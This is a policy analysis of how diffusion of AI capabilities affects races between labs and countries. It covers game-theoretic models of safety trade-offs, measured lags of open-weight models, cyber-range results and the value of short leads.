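Few in the industry expect unilateral slowdowns to work as a substitute for an agreement, even if one is hard to reach. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among AI's builders that progress may soon have to slow, but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow development.

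*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the responses to Amodei's call for slower progress that September. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the general direction. Yet each of them could slow only his own company, and a company that paused while the others continued might lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Investors add to the pressure to keep going. The paper cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone had entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

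In Gan's model, if one of three laboratories slows alone to the pace of the common rule, it achieves only 27 percent of the rule's benefit, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent. Milder restraint by one laboratory achieves a similarly small share of what the same restraint by all three would. If one laboratory limits research to 10 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls to 68 percent, while a rule holding all three to that limit would lower it to 52 percent.

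Most of the shortfall arises because the other two laboratories produce two thirds of the danger. If they carried on as before, one laboratory's restraint would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 61 percent. They slow down somewhat in response, which lowers it further to 57 percent. If ten laboratories shared the same total danger and the other nine did not respond, one laboratory's restraint would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 71 percent, a twentieth of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

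A cautious laboratory also cannot count on its rivals to slow down in response. When one laboratory slows slightly, each rival becomes more likely to win the prize. A rival then has more to lose in a disaster, which is a reason to slow down. But it also faces less competition, so a head start may improve its chances by more than before, which is a reason to speed up. In the model, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the value of a laboratory's own company, where N is the number of laboratories. This threshold is 3 times for three laboratories, 8 times for four and 80 times for ten. Gan sets the prize at exactly 3 times, so a small step by one of three laboratories has no effect on the others, and with four or more laboratories the rivals would have reason to speed up. The formula covers only small changes between evenly matched laboratories. Drastic restraint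 by one of three still slows the other two, as the fall to 57 percent shows.

A joint promise to slow down would not last without enforcement either, because each laboratory could gain by breaking it. Six companies that make AI models or chips joined a voluntary pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. Each company agreed to set up internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. The agreement among six competitors counts against the most pessimistic view of how hard it is for larger groups to agree. But they agreed to safety controls and checks, which all of them could accept without giving up a lead. It is hard to tell from a single case whether a smaller group would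 have agreed to more.

Rosenbacke and colleagues are more hopeful about small first steps. They looked at fifty older safeguards, such as referees in sport and the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line, and found that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. They suggest that a laboratory start by publishing who has the power to stop a project and how much time it spends on building and on checking. This would barely set a laboratory back in the race, because it would not have to slow down. The suggestion therefore addresses a different problem from the one in Gan's model, where only slower research or more safety work makes the laboratories safer.

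### The time that a lead buys

The other argument against diffusion applies even if there are only two developers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made it in "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" (2017). Some safety methods take time or make a system less capable. A developer that is six months ahead can spend five months on such a method and still finish first, but a developer that is two months ahead cannot. Bostrom worried that sharing source code and scientific findings would narrow the gap between the front-runners, so that none of them could use these methods and still finish first. He still expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good, and he favored sharing safety methods in the long term too.

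Askell and colleagues extend the point to races in which companies compete to stay ahead indefinitely. The larger the front-runner's lead, the less it gains by giving up safety for speed.

Amodei applies similar reasoning to countries. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of advanced AI. By September 2026, he believed researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their companies' lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

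That limit is tight, because Parrack puts the American lead in research at a few months, well short of the year or two that Amodei would like. To get the rest of that time, the United States would need either a longer lead or an agreement with China. Amodei wants it to pursue both by keeping its export controls while it negotiates. Anthropic likewise urges democracies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

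A national lead is also of little use to a company with domestic rivals close behind. If three American companies are level with one another, none can use the country's lead over China to take more time for safety unless the other two do the same. Diffusion inside the United States can therefore prevent companies from using the lead this way, even when diffusion abroad hasn't reduced it. This is one reason Amodei wants companies in democracies to coordinate.

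### How long a leader can stop

*Agreements Have a Clock* models a leading country that pauses while a follower six months behind continues. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, which closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month. As the gap narrows, the follower slows down because there is less left to copy.

A simplified version shows how much this matters. Suppose the follower is 100 points behind. Its own research adds 3.4 points a month, and it copies 13.2 percent of the remaining gap each month. It starts out at 16.6 points a month, a pace that would close the gap in six months. But after six months it still has 31 points to go, and copying adds only about 4 points a month. It draws level after twelve months. If G is the gap, a is the progress from the follower's own research and c is the fraction of the gap that it copies each month, a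 leader that stops stays ahead for

ln(1 + cG/a) / c

months. A six-month lead thus gives this leader a year.

The full model, in which research speeds up as AI improves, also gives a catch-up time of twelve months, but this is an assumption. The model's copying rate and research speed are set to match the AI Futures Project's suggested lead of four to eight months and catch-up time of about a year. The model then estimates that halving the copying rate would lengthen the catch-up time by 2.9 months, to 14.9, and lower the chance of a catastrophe in either country from 29 to 18 percent.

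Only 4.4 of those points come from the slower copying. The other 6.9 depend on the leader using its extra time to extend its pause from about 12 months to 15, rather than to increase its lead. Slowing the follower's research also helps, though by less in the cases the paper tries. A 25 percent cut in the follower's research speed adds about a month and a half to the catch-up time.

The estimate also assumes that the danger ends in both countries as soon as either completes the takeoff, perhaps because the winner can use its AI to protect everyone. Otherwise, the follower still goes through its own dangerous period, so a lead provides lasting safety only if the leader can deal with the danger from the follower after winning. If both countries pause for two years, the chance of catastrophe is 7 percent when the first to finish ends the danger and 79 percent when both have to finish.

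Halving the copying rate in the model also makes the follower slower overall, which complicates the result. If the follower instead keeps the same starting speed but gets all of it from its own research, a leader that stops stays ahead for only six months, not twelve. Copying shortens leads, but a follower that depends on it also slows down when the leader does, as the AI Futures Project argues. Bostrom's worry therefore applies most clearly when diffusion has already closed the gap or enabled followers to advance without help.

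Parrack thinks American laboratories have room for caution mostly because they have more computing power. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as many chips as a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast with equally capable models. It could match Chinese progress with some of its chips and use the rest for safety and security, even if it had lost its lead in research. On this view, convergence in computing power would do more harm than a short lag between American and Chinese models. A rival could still steal the leader's latest models, but Parrack argues that slowing down would give American laboratories time to protect them.

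### Whether a secure leader would cooperate

A leader that has time to be careful may not use it that way. Amodei argues that a leading company can do more to move others toward good safety practices, because talented people and customers favor the leader and rivals copy what attracts those people. But he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

It is also unclear how a follower would respond to a large gap. Noahpinion, an economics blog, argues that China would be much more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States were comfortably ahead. Bauschard fears that China might instead see a large American lead as a reason to act while it still can. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became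 permanent.

The payoffs in *Agreements Have a Clock* partly support Bauschard's argument. A follower that expects to lose an open race has less to gain from an agreement that preserves the existing balance of power, and is more tempted to advance in secret. This result depends on the assumption that cooperation would leave the follower with the same share of power it would win by racing. A leader could offer better terms, such as a share of AI's economic benefits, and a large lead would give it more to offer.

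### Whether the leaders could settle it among themselves

Those who see diffusion as helpful reply to the argument about numbers that an agreement on the pace of frontier AI needs only the developers who could build something more dangerous than what already exists, not everyone who can train a good model. Amodei counted three to five American companies and one Chinese company at or near the frontier, for a total of four to six parties. If each had a 95 percent chance of complying, all of them would comply between 74 and 81 percent of the time. Congress could also bind the American companies by law, leaving two governments to negotiate. Axelrod and Keohane thought that cooperation between rivals was easier when they were few and shared a large stake, and *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that a pause between the two leading AI powers would meet both conditions.

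But the danger depends on what a system can do, not on its rank. If the leaders stop, the developers behind them soon reach the level where the leaders chose to stop, perhaps with less safety research to rely on. According to the same paper, the common rule that would cut the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent without a foreign rival is so slow that a follower racing six months behind would overtake the leader after about 14 months. With no extra safety research, the best constant pace that keeps the leader in front leaves a 57 percent chance of catastrophe, with 33 points coming from the follower and 24 from the leader.

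In the model, some domestic limits even raise the worldwide risk of catastrophe. One caps the monthly risk that the leading country's laboratories may run, and another makes them wait before using a new AI model in their research. These rules lower the chance of catastrophe at the leader's own frontier from 75 percent to 65 and 68 percent, respectively. With the follower racing, however, they raise the worldwide chance from 80 percent to 97 and 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader most when its systems are already very capable, which gives the follower time to catch up and leaves the world with two highly dangerous programs instead of one.

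The group of followers would probably grow during a long pause. Goldstein and Salib estimate that the cost of a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model at the frozen frontier would cost about one twenty-third as much to train after three years. The actual fall would likely be smaller, because the leaders would produce fewer new ideas for followers to copy. But an agreement that began with four to six parties could still need many more by the end.

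The leaders could limit that growth if they controlled the supply of advanced chips, as long as new methods did not make those chips unnecessary. Otherwise they would have to persuade each newcomer to join the agreement before it reached their level. In the model, the first newcomer reaches that level only a year after the leaders stop, and a newcomer that knew this could demand major concessions in return for signing.

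## Whether a lead of a few months could still be decisive

The argument that diffusion helps cooperation assumes that a short lead can't give anyone a lasting advantage. If it can, diffusion leaves that advantage as large as before and only gives more developers a chance to gain it. Whether a short lead could be decisive depends on how long leads are and on what a developer or government could do with one before its rivals caught up.

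### How long leads are now

The best measurements are of open-weight models, which anyone can compare with the closed models that companies keep on their own servers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of AI ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models, including DeepSeek's R1, were two to six months behind when their weights came out.

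The 93-day figure overstates how far Moonshot was behind Anthropic. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), 52 days after Anthropic released the closed model that Kimi matched. The other 41 days are the 12 that Moonshot then took to publish the weights and the 29 that had passed since.

Followers are further behind in some skills than in others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind in hacking as of October 2026. In general ability, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months between January and May. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested two slightly older models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with a lag of six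 to ten months for most of 2025.

All these figures compare models that outsiders can use. A race for a decisive lead depends on the best model inside each company, and there seems to be no public measurement of how far internal models are ahead of released ones. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, about a week before the launch. OpenAI must have had the model for at least that long before releasing it, and probably longer.

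Leaders and followers both hold models back before release, so the public lag could be longer or shorter than the real one. If a leader keeps each model to itself for three months and a follower does so for one, a public lag of three months means a real lag of five.

### What the measures miss

The choice of test can double the measured lag. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them with questions that developers cannot see. Open-weight models are eight to ten months behind on the hidden questions and only four to six months behind on the public ones. One likely reason is that public questions get into training data. Judged only by a different index from the one Raschka used, Moonshot had almost caught up when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 55, above three leading American models at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

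Hacking tests also give mixed results. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at finding known security flaws but trailed both at turning flaws into working attacks. Turning flaws into attacks matters more to anyone hoping to use a lead against a rival. Such differences help explain why informed observers assess the same models differently. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with Western intelligence agencies that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools away from malicious users. CAISI, the American government's center for testing AI, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight hacking model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

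A lag measured in months also leaves out the price of running a model, which is often lower for followers. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. A user who needs thousands of attempts might prefer the lagging model at a forty-fifth of the price.

Two countries with equally good models would still be unequal if one had the computing power to run many more copies. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko 2026) reports that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, because demand exceeded its capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve those customers on their own chips, but it gives Moonshot no extra chips for research. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root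 of computing power. Parrack estimates that the United States has a nine-to-one advantage in computing power, which would make American research about three times as fast if each country pooled its chips.

### If AI speeds up AI research

A short lead matters most if AI begins to do AI research. Better models would then produce still better ones sooner, in a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement or, in its extreme form, an intelligence explosion. Anyone a few months behind would have weaker AI researchers at the time when those researchers determined the pace of progress.

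Gan's takeoff model makes it possible to put numbers on this. Capability F runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at its end. Two things speed up research along the way. AI makes the same chips ten times as productive by the end as at the start, and the growing stock of chips doubles research capacity every year. Progress at month t is therefore proportional to 10^F × 2^(t/12). If the takeoff lasts T months, adding up that progress gives

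F(t) = −log₁₀[1 − 0.9 × (2^(t/12) − 1) / (2^(T/12) − 1)].

Gan does not calculate how far along a follower would be when the leader finishes, so the percentages below are this report's own calculations from Gan's equations. They assume that the follower moves along the same path as the leader, three or six months later. Gan's main case is an 18-month takeoff, and the other two lengths are the shortest and longest that Gan tries.

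| Length of takeoff | Progress of a follower three months behind | Progress of a follower six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 34% | 12% |
| 18 months | 49% | 29% |
| 36 months | 58% | 40% |

In the 18-month case, a follower six months behind is 29 percent of the way through its takeoff when the leader finishes, and one three months behind is about halfway. When the six-month follower started, the leader was only 10 percent of the way through. The difference in capability between them grew from 10 to 71 percentage points, although the lag stayed at six months.

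Growth in computing power accounts for part of this. If AI did not speed up research and the takeoff still lasted 18 months, the follower six months behind would be 55 percent of the way through when the leader finished. AI's speedup of research lowers that to 29 percent.

These percentages are positions on an index, so a follower that is 29 percent of the way along does not necessarily have 29 percent of the leader's power. Research speed is easier to interpret. When the leader finishes, its AI makes research ten times as fast as at the start of the takeoff with the same chips, while the follower's AI makes it about twice as fast. Copying would narrow this gap, but a leader that saw the takeoff coming might stop releasing its best models, leaving followers less to copy just when the gap was widening fastest. A follower with fewer chips would also advance more slowly than the calculation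 assumes.

Nobody knows whether AI will speed up research enough to make a lead of a few months decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. The paper also cites the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal about five years of progress at the ordinary pace. Skeptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement, production and everyday use, which AI may not speed up nearly as much.

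### A threshold crossed between generations

A short lead can also matter without any feedback loop, if a small improvement lets a model complete a task it would otherwise fail. AISI has recently seen this in hacking. It tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which represents a small and weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI did not plant a way in.

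AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved for a long time. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429, and that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168.

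The test was easier than an attack on a real company. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody defended the network during the attack, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Still, these conditions do little to explain why one generation always failed and the next always succeeded.

The arithmetic of long tasks may explain part of it. The Last Ones, for example, requires 32 steps in sequence. If the steps are independent and each allows one try, a model that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time will complete the whole attack in only 3 percent of its attempts, but one that succeeds 99 percent of the time will complete it in 72 percent. A general index might show a modest improvement between these models, although only the second is of much use to an attacker.

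A follower can therefore be close on average and still lack the ability that matters. GLM-5.2 was released two months after AISI reported Mythos Preview's success on The Last Ones. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI has not settled on a reason, which could be a lack of hacking skill or trouble sustaining a long plan. It also warns that the lag it measured does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in capability as quickly.

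But crossing such a threshold first does not leave a rival powerless. The leader can use its head start for defense, and AISI describes the lag as preparation time in which organizations with access to the best closed models can fix their weaknesses. Yet even a leader with much better hacking tools would face rivals who could hack back with older models. In October 2026, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, which it linked partly to cheap open models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new.

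### From a lead to dominance

People who want their country to race usually have more in mind than a successful hacking campaign. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss the strongest form of decisive lead, which would allow complete world domination. Those who expect such a lead argue that AI able to do most or all human work would give its owner vast economic and technological superiority, and then military superiority.

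*The Manhattan Trap* sets two conditions for a decisive military advantage. Superintelligence would have to bring an extremely rapid leap in military capability, because rivals could match gradual gains with their own projects. It would also have to undermine existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Even then, a rival that recognized the danger early could threaten or attack the project before it was finished. The leader would therefore need to move quickly from AI that doesn't worry rivals enough to intervene to AI that they can't resist.

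Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build such AI could dominate the rest. Their reasons are nuclear deterrence, the time it takes to deploy new technology and diminishing returns.

Deterrence is the most important of these between the United States and China, since even a much weaker country can deter an attack if some of its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. Rendall and colleagues describe how AI might undermine deterrence by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers so that an attacker could destroy them, or by helping to build a missile defense that nothing gets through. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. His argument seems strong for a lead of a few months, because the attacker would have to find nearly every weapon and be sure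 that it had. The argument doesn't apply to countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally.

Deployment time needs more care. If a new weapon takes two years to build, a country with a six-month lead in AI will still have it six months before its rival does. The delay protects the rival only if it can prepare a defense in the meantime. Suppose the leader needs D months to turn its AI into a way of disarming the rival. The rival catches up in AI after L months and then needs C months to build a countermeasure. It is safe if

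L + C ≤ D.

With a D of 24 months and a C of 12, the rival can tolerate a lead of up to a year. If AI cut D to six months and C to four, even a three-month lead would be dangerous. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the danger of a lead depends on D and C as well as on its length. The rival can improve its position without catching up in AI, for instance by building more submarines now.

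Diminishing returns determine whether the leader's advantage lasts after it finishes its takeoff. In the calculation from Gan's equations, the follower finishes six months later. If further progress has become hard by then, the leader will have advanced only slightly and the two will be nearly level again, so the leader would have had to use its 71-point lead within those six months. If research keeps accelerating instead, the gap will be wider than before when the follower finishes.

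### What governments would have to believe

Diffusion matters most to governments that think a rival with a lead of several years could dominate them but one with a lead of several months could not. It changes little for a government that fully trusts its nuclear deterrent, because the stakes for that government are already limited, at least in military terms. It also does not reassure a government that expects an intelligence explosion in which a lead of a few weeks would be decisive, because cutting the lag from six months to three would still leave that government exposed.

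Such a government would have to believe that it could catch up and respond long before its rival could turn better AI into a disarming weapon. It would also have to believe that lags will stay as short as they are today during a takeoff, when the leader has the most reason to hide its work. The measured lags of about three to seven months apply only to released models and today's pace of research. A government with few advanced chips would also have to believe that it could use copied ideas at scale.

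A government that believed all this would find losing the race far less frightening. It might still want to be first for the sake of its economy, but it would not need to treat second place as a threat to its survival.

A government that rejects these beliefs does not necessarily have a reason to race. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that superintelligence could be decisive only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when losing control of it is most likely. The conditions that make a lead of a few months valuable therefore also make it dangerous to the leader. It is uncertain whether governments see it that way. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could look at the same public scores and disagree about who was ahead and by how much. They add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike can make states quick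 to attack in a crisis.

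## Whether closer rivals become more careful or more reckless

Suppose diffusion cuts a rival's lag from a year to a month while the number of developers stays the same. Both sides have more reason to call off the race, since either could lose it. But if they keep racing, a small advantage could decide who wins, so they also have more reason to cut corners.

### Why equals might prefer a truce

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that DeepSeek's release of R1 strengthened the case for cooperation, although many Americans concluded that the United States had to race harder. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner with a 9.5-mile head start should run, but two runners who start together should agree to cancel the race, giving up the money so that neither dies.

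Some simple algebra shows when a country would accept such a truce. Let W be what it would gain by winning, compared with the status quo, and L what it would suffer by losing. If its chance of winning is p, racing is worth pW − (1 − p)L and a truce is worth zero. It prefers the truce if

p < L / (W + L).

If losing is twice as bad as winning is good, a side will accept a truce only when its chance of winning is below two thirds. Two equal rivals each have a chance of one half, so both accept. If one of them had an 80 percent chance, it would refuse even if the other wanted to sign. A truce therefore depends on the favorite's odds, which are lowest when the two sides are evenly matched. A government that values victory more than it fears defeat would still race at even odds.

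These are the odds of winning the whole race, so having equally good models today is not enough. Chinese models trailed American ones by only a few months in late 2026, but the United States might still consider itself the clear favorite because it had far more computing power. Spillover without convergence may not produce the parity the argument needs.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that level rivals gain little from extra effort. They suppose that the value of a lead grows faster than the lead itself. AI that is 5 percent better might bring its owner an extra 5 percent of the world economy, while AI that is 10 percent better might bring 20 percent. The first step ahead is then worth the least, and the rival can erase it by investing as much. In their footrace, however, the winner gets the same prize whatever the margin, so extra effort is worth the most when the runners are level. Goldstein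 and Salib accept that the runners should "run like mad" if they cannot cancel the race.

### Why equals might cut corners

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race that nobody can cancel. Two states start with research capabilities that may differ. Each chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and each unit of safety lowers its performance by one unit. The state with the higher performance is more likely to win. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival wins safely and 0 in a disaster, so η measures how much it minds losing.

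A performance advantage of d multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(md), where m is the contest sensitivity per unit of performance instead of per month. The paper calls m "decisiveness."

If m is extremely large, the better performer always wins. The laggard then cuts safety until winning is worth no more to it than letting the leader win, which happens when its safety level is 1 − η times the leader's. The leader can afford to be safer than the laggard only by the size of its lead in capability, Δ. The leader's safety level is therefore

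s = Δ + (1 − η)s, so s = Δ/η,

up to a maximum of 1. If η is 0.9, a lead of 0.9 allows full precautions. A lead of 0.45 leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster, and with no lead at all disaster is certain.

Luck makes the outcome less extreme. Suppose the states are level and one gives up a little safety. Its chance of winning rises by m/4 for each unit it gives up, and winning instead of losing is worth ηs. But it also has a one-half chance of winning and then having to use a less safe system. The two effects balance when (m/4)ηs = 1/2, so level rivals choose a safety level of 2/(mη), again capped at 1.

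The percentages below come from solving Emery-Xu and colleagues' equations with η set to 0.9 and both states aware of the gap. Their paper does not list them.

| Contest sensitivity (m) | Chance of disaster if level | With a gap of 0.3 | With a gap of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 72% | 64% | 44% |
| 4 | 44% | 40% | 28% |
| 2 | 0% | 3% | 6% |

At the two higher values of m, closing the gap makes a disaster more likely, because giving up a little safety changes the odds of winning most when rivals are level. At the lowest value, performance matters so little that level rivals take full precautions. A rival that is behind still gives up a little safety, because its poor safety matters only if it wins, and it doesn't expect to win often.

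Diffusion could change both the gap and the contest sensitivity, m. If it closed a gap of 0.6 and also halved m from 8 to 4, the chance of disaster would stay at 44 percent. If it closed the gap but left m at 8, the chance would rise to 72 percent. In this model, diffusion lowers the chance of disaster only if it makes a head start less useful as well as harder to keep.

The danger is greater if the loser's system can also cause a disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, because the outcome also depends on its rival's. If the two states' precautions count equally, evenly matched rivals with an m of 4 face a 69 percent chance of disaster instead of 44 percent.

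States also have to know how close they are. They compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they learn that they are close. In the main example used by Emery-Xu and colleagues, making capabilities public lowers the average danger when m is below about 6 and raises it when m is higher, compared with a race in which each state knows only its own capability. Public test scores and open-weight releases reveal a good deal about the gap, so they could make a race less dangerous when a small lead matters little and more dangerous when it matters a lot.

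### When the laggard is the greater danger

In that model, a state can become safer only by giving up performance. In practice, a state might also wait until it understands the technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that decide in every period whether to deploy a risky technology or wait.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and may move up a level at the end of a period. At level 3 it can deploy safely, and is sure to win by doing so unless its rival has also reached level 3. Before that, it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. A state at level 2 can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. In one illustration, the most powerful version has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster and the weaker one a 1 percent chance. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing lowers the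 loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1 and measures the hostility between the states.

Consider two states tied at level 2. If both wait for level 3, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is e/2. Suppose that deploying the weaker version ends the race with probability f, which includes a probability d of disaster. Deploying early then pays if

f × e/2 > d.

Friendly rivals wait until the technology is safe, while more hostile ones deploy early.

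A laggard at level 1 can build only the version with the 11 percent risk. If hostility is moderate, or that version is unlikely to work, the laggard waits. Narrowing the gap then increases the danger, because the laggard starts deploying once it catches up. But if hostility is high and the version has a decent chance of working, the laggard deploys while it is still behind. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the laggard can get the same performance with a 1 percent risk.

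As a very hostile laggard catches up, the danger may therefore rise before it falls. A state with no hope of winning doesn't gamble, one that has almost caught up does, and an equal can be more careful. These results describe the safest stable outcome for each set of conditions, but real rivals could settle on a worse one.

Whether AI developers would become more careful as they caught up depends on whether knowledge of how to control AI spreads along with the ability to build it. In the model, a state that moves up a level learns how to build a stronger system and how to control it at the same time. A developer that steals an AI system's parameters, or trains on its outputs, could match its performance without learning what the leader knows about how the system fails. It would then compete with the leader as an equal but still face the risks of a developer that is behind.

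Sharing safety methods would help with that, but it can also backfire. In another illustration, with e at 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage if doing so has less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Slightly above 17 percent, the laggard holds off. A modest safety improvement that brings the risk just below that point therefore raises the overall danger, because it leads a cautious laggard to deploy.

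### What people do when they fall behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants played online in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round they chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned them more that round, 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one.

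The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

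The researchers recruited 471 people, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them in 172 pairs. On average, players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time in the group with the lowest maximum risk and 56 percent of the time in each of the other two groups. The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference, and players' attitudes to risk, measured in an earlier gambling task, did not predict their choices.

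The finding about falling behind comes from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That would raise a 50 percent chance of an unsafe choice to 57 percent. The result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. The estimate reverses after a player's own unsafe choice, when players who were ahead were more likely to choose unsafe development again.

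The rival's last move predicted players' choices more reliably. If a player had chosen safe development and the rival had not, the player's odds of making an unsafe choice next time were about 84 percent higher, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. The experiment therefore offers stronger evidence that people match a reckless rival than that falling behind makes them reckless.

Even that evidence is indirect, because players created the gaps through their own earlier choices rather than being assigned to lead or trail. A setback also hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both sides. And since the players had no way to negotiate, their behavior is weak evidence of whether equals would agree to a truce.

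### Trading technology for restraint

Rivals that can negotiate have other options, including a deal that works best when one is ahead. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analyze this deal, in which the laggard stops its research and the leader shares some of its discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully.

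In the model, two states decide in each period whether to pay for AI research. Discoveries bring everyday economic benefits, and any new discovery at the frontier might be transformative AI, which gives its owner a lasting benefit and does lasting harm to the other state. Research also occasionally causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the deal, the leader hands over one older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

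A laggard that is close behind would rather race, because it might win. A leader that is far ahead would rather keep its discoveries, because it will probably win anyway. In one example, the deal works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the laggard refuses, and if it is three or more, the leader refuses. By narrowing the gap, diffusion could make the deal possible with a distant laggard or impossible with a closer one.

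The range exists only under certain conditions. If the everyday benefits of research are small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a deal, so a wide gap also prevents a race. If those benefits are very large, no deal works, whatever the size of the gap.

Lower stakes can also prevent a deal. When the harm from losing falls from 4 to 1 in the same example, no gap between the rivals makes a deal possible. The laggard would gladly stop, but the leader no longer fears losing enough to share its discoveries, so both keep researching for the everyday benefits. This is a problem for the view that diffusion helps by making defeat less harmful.

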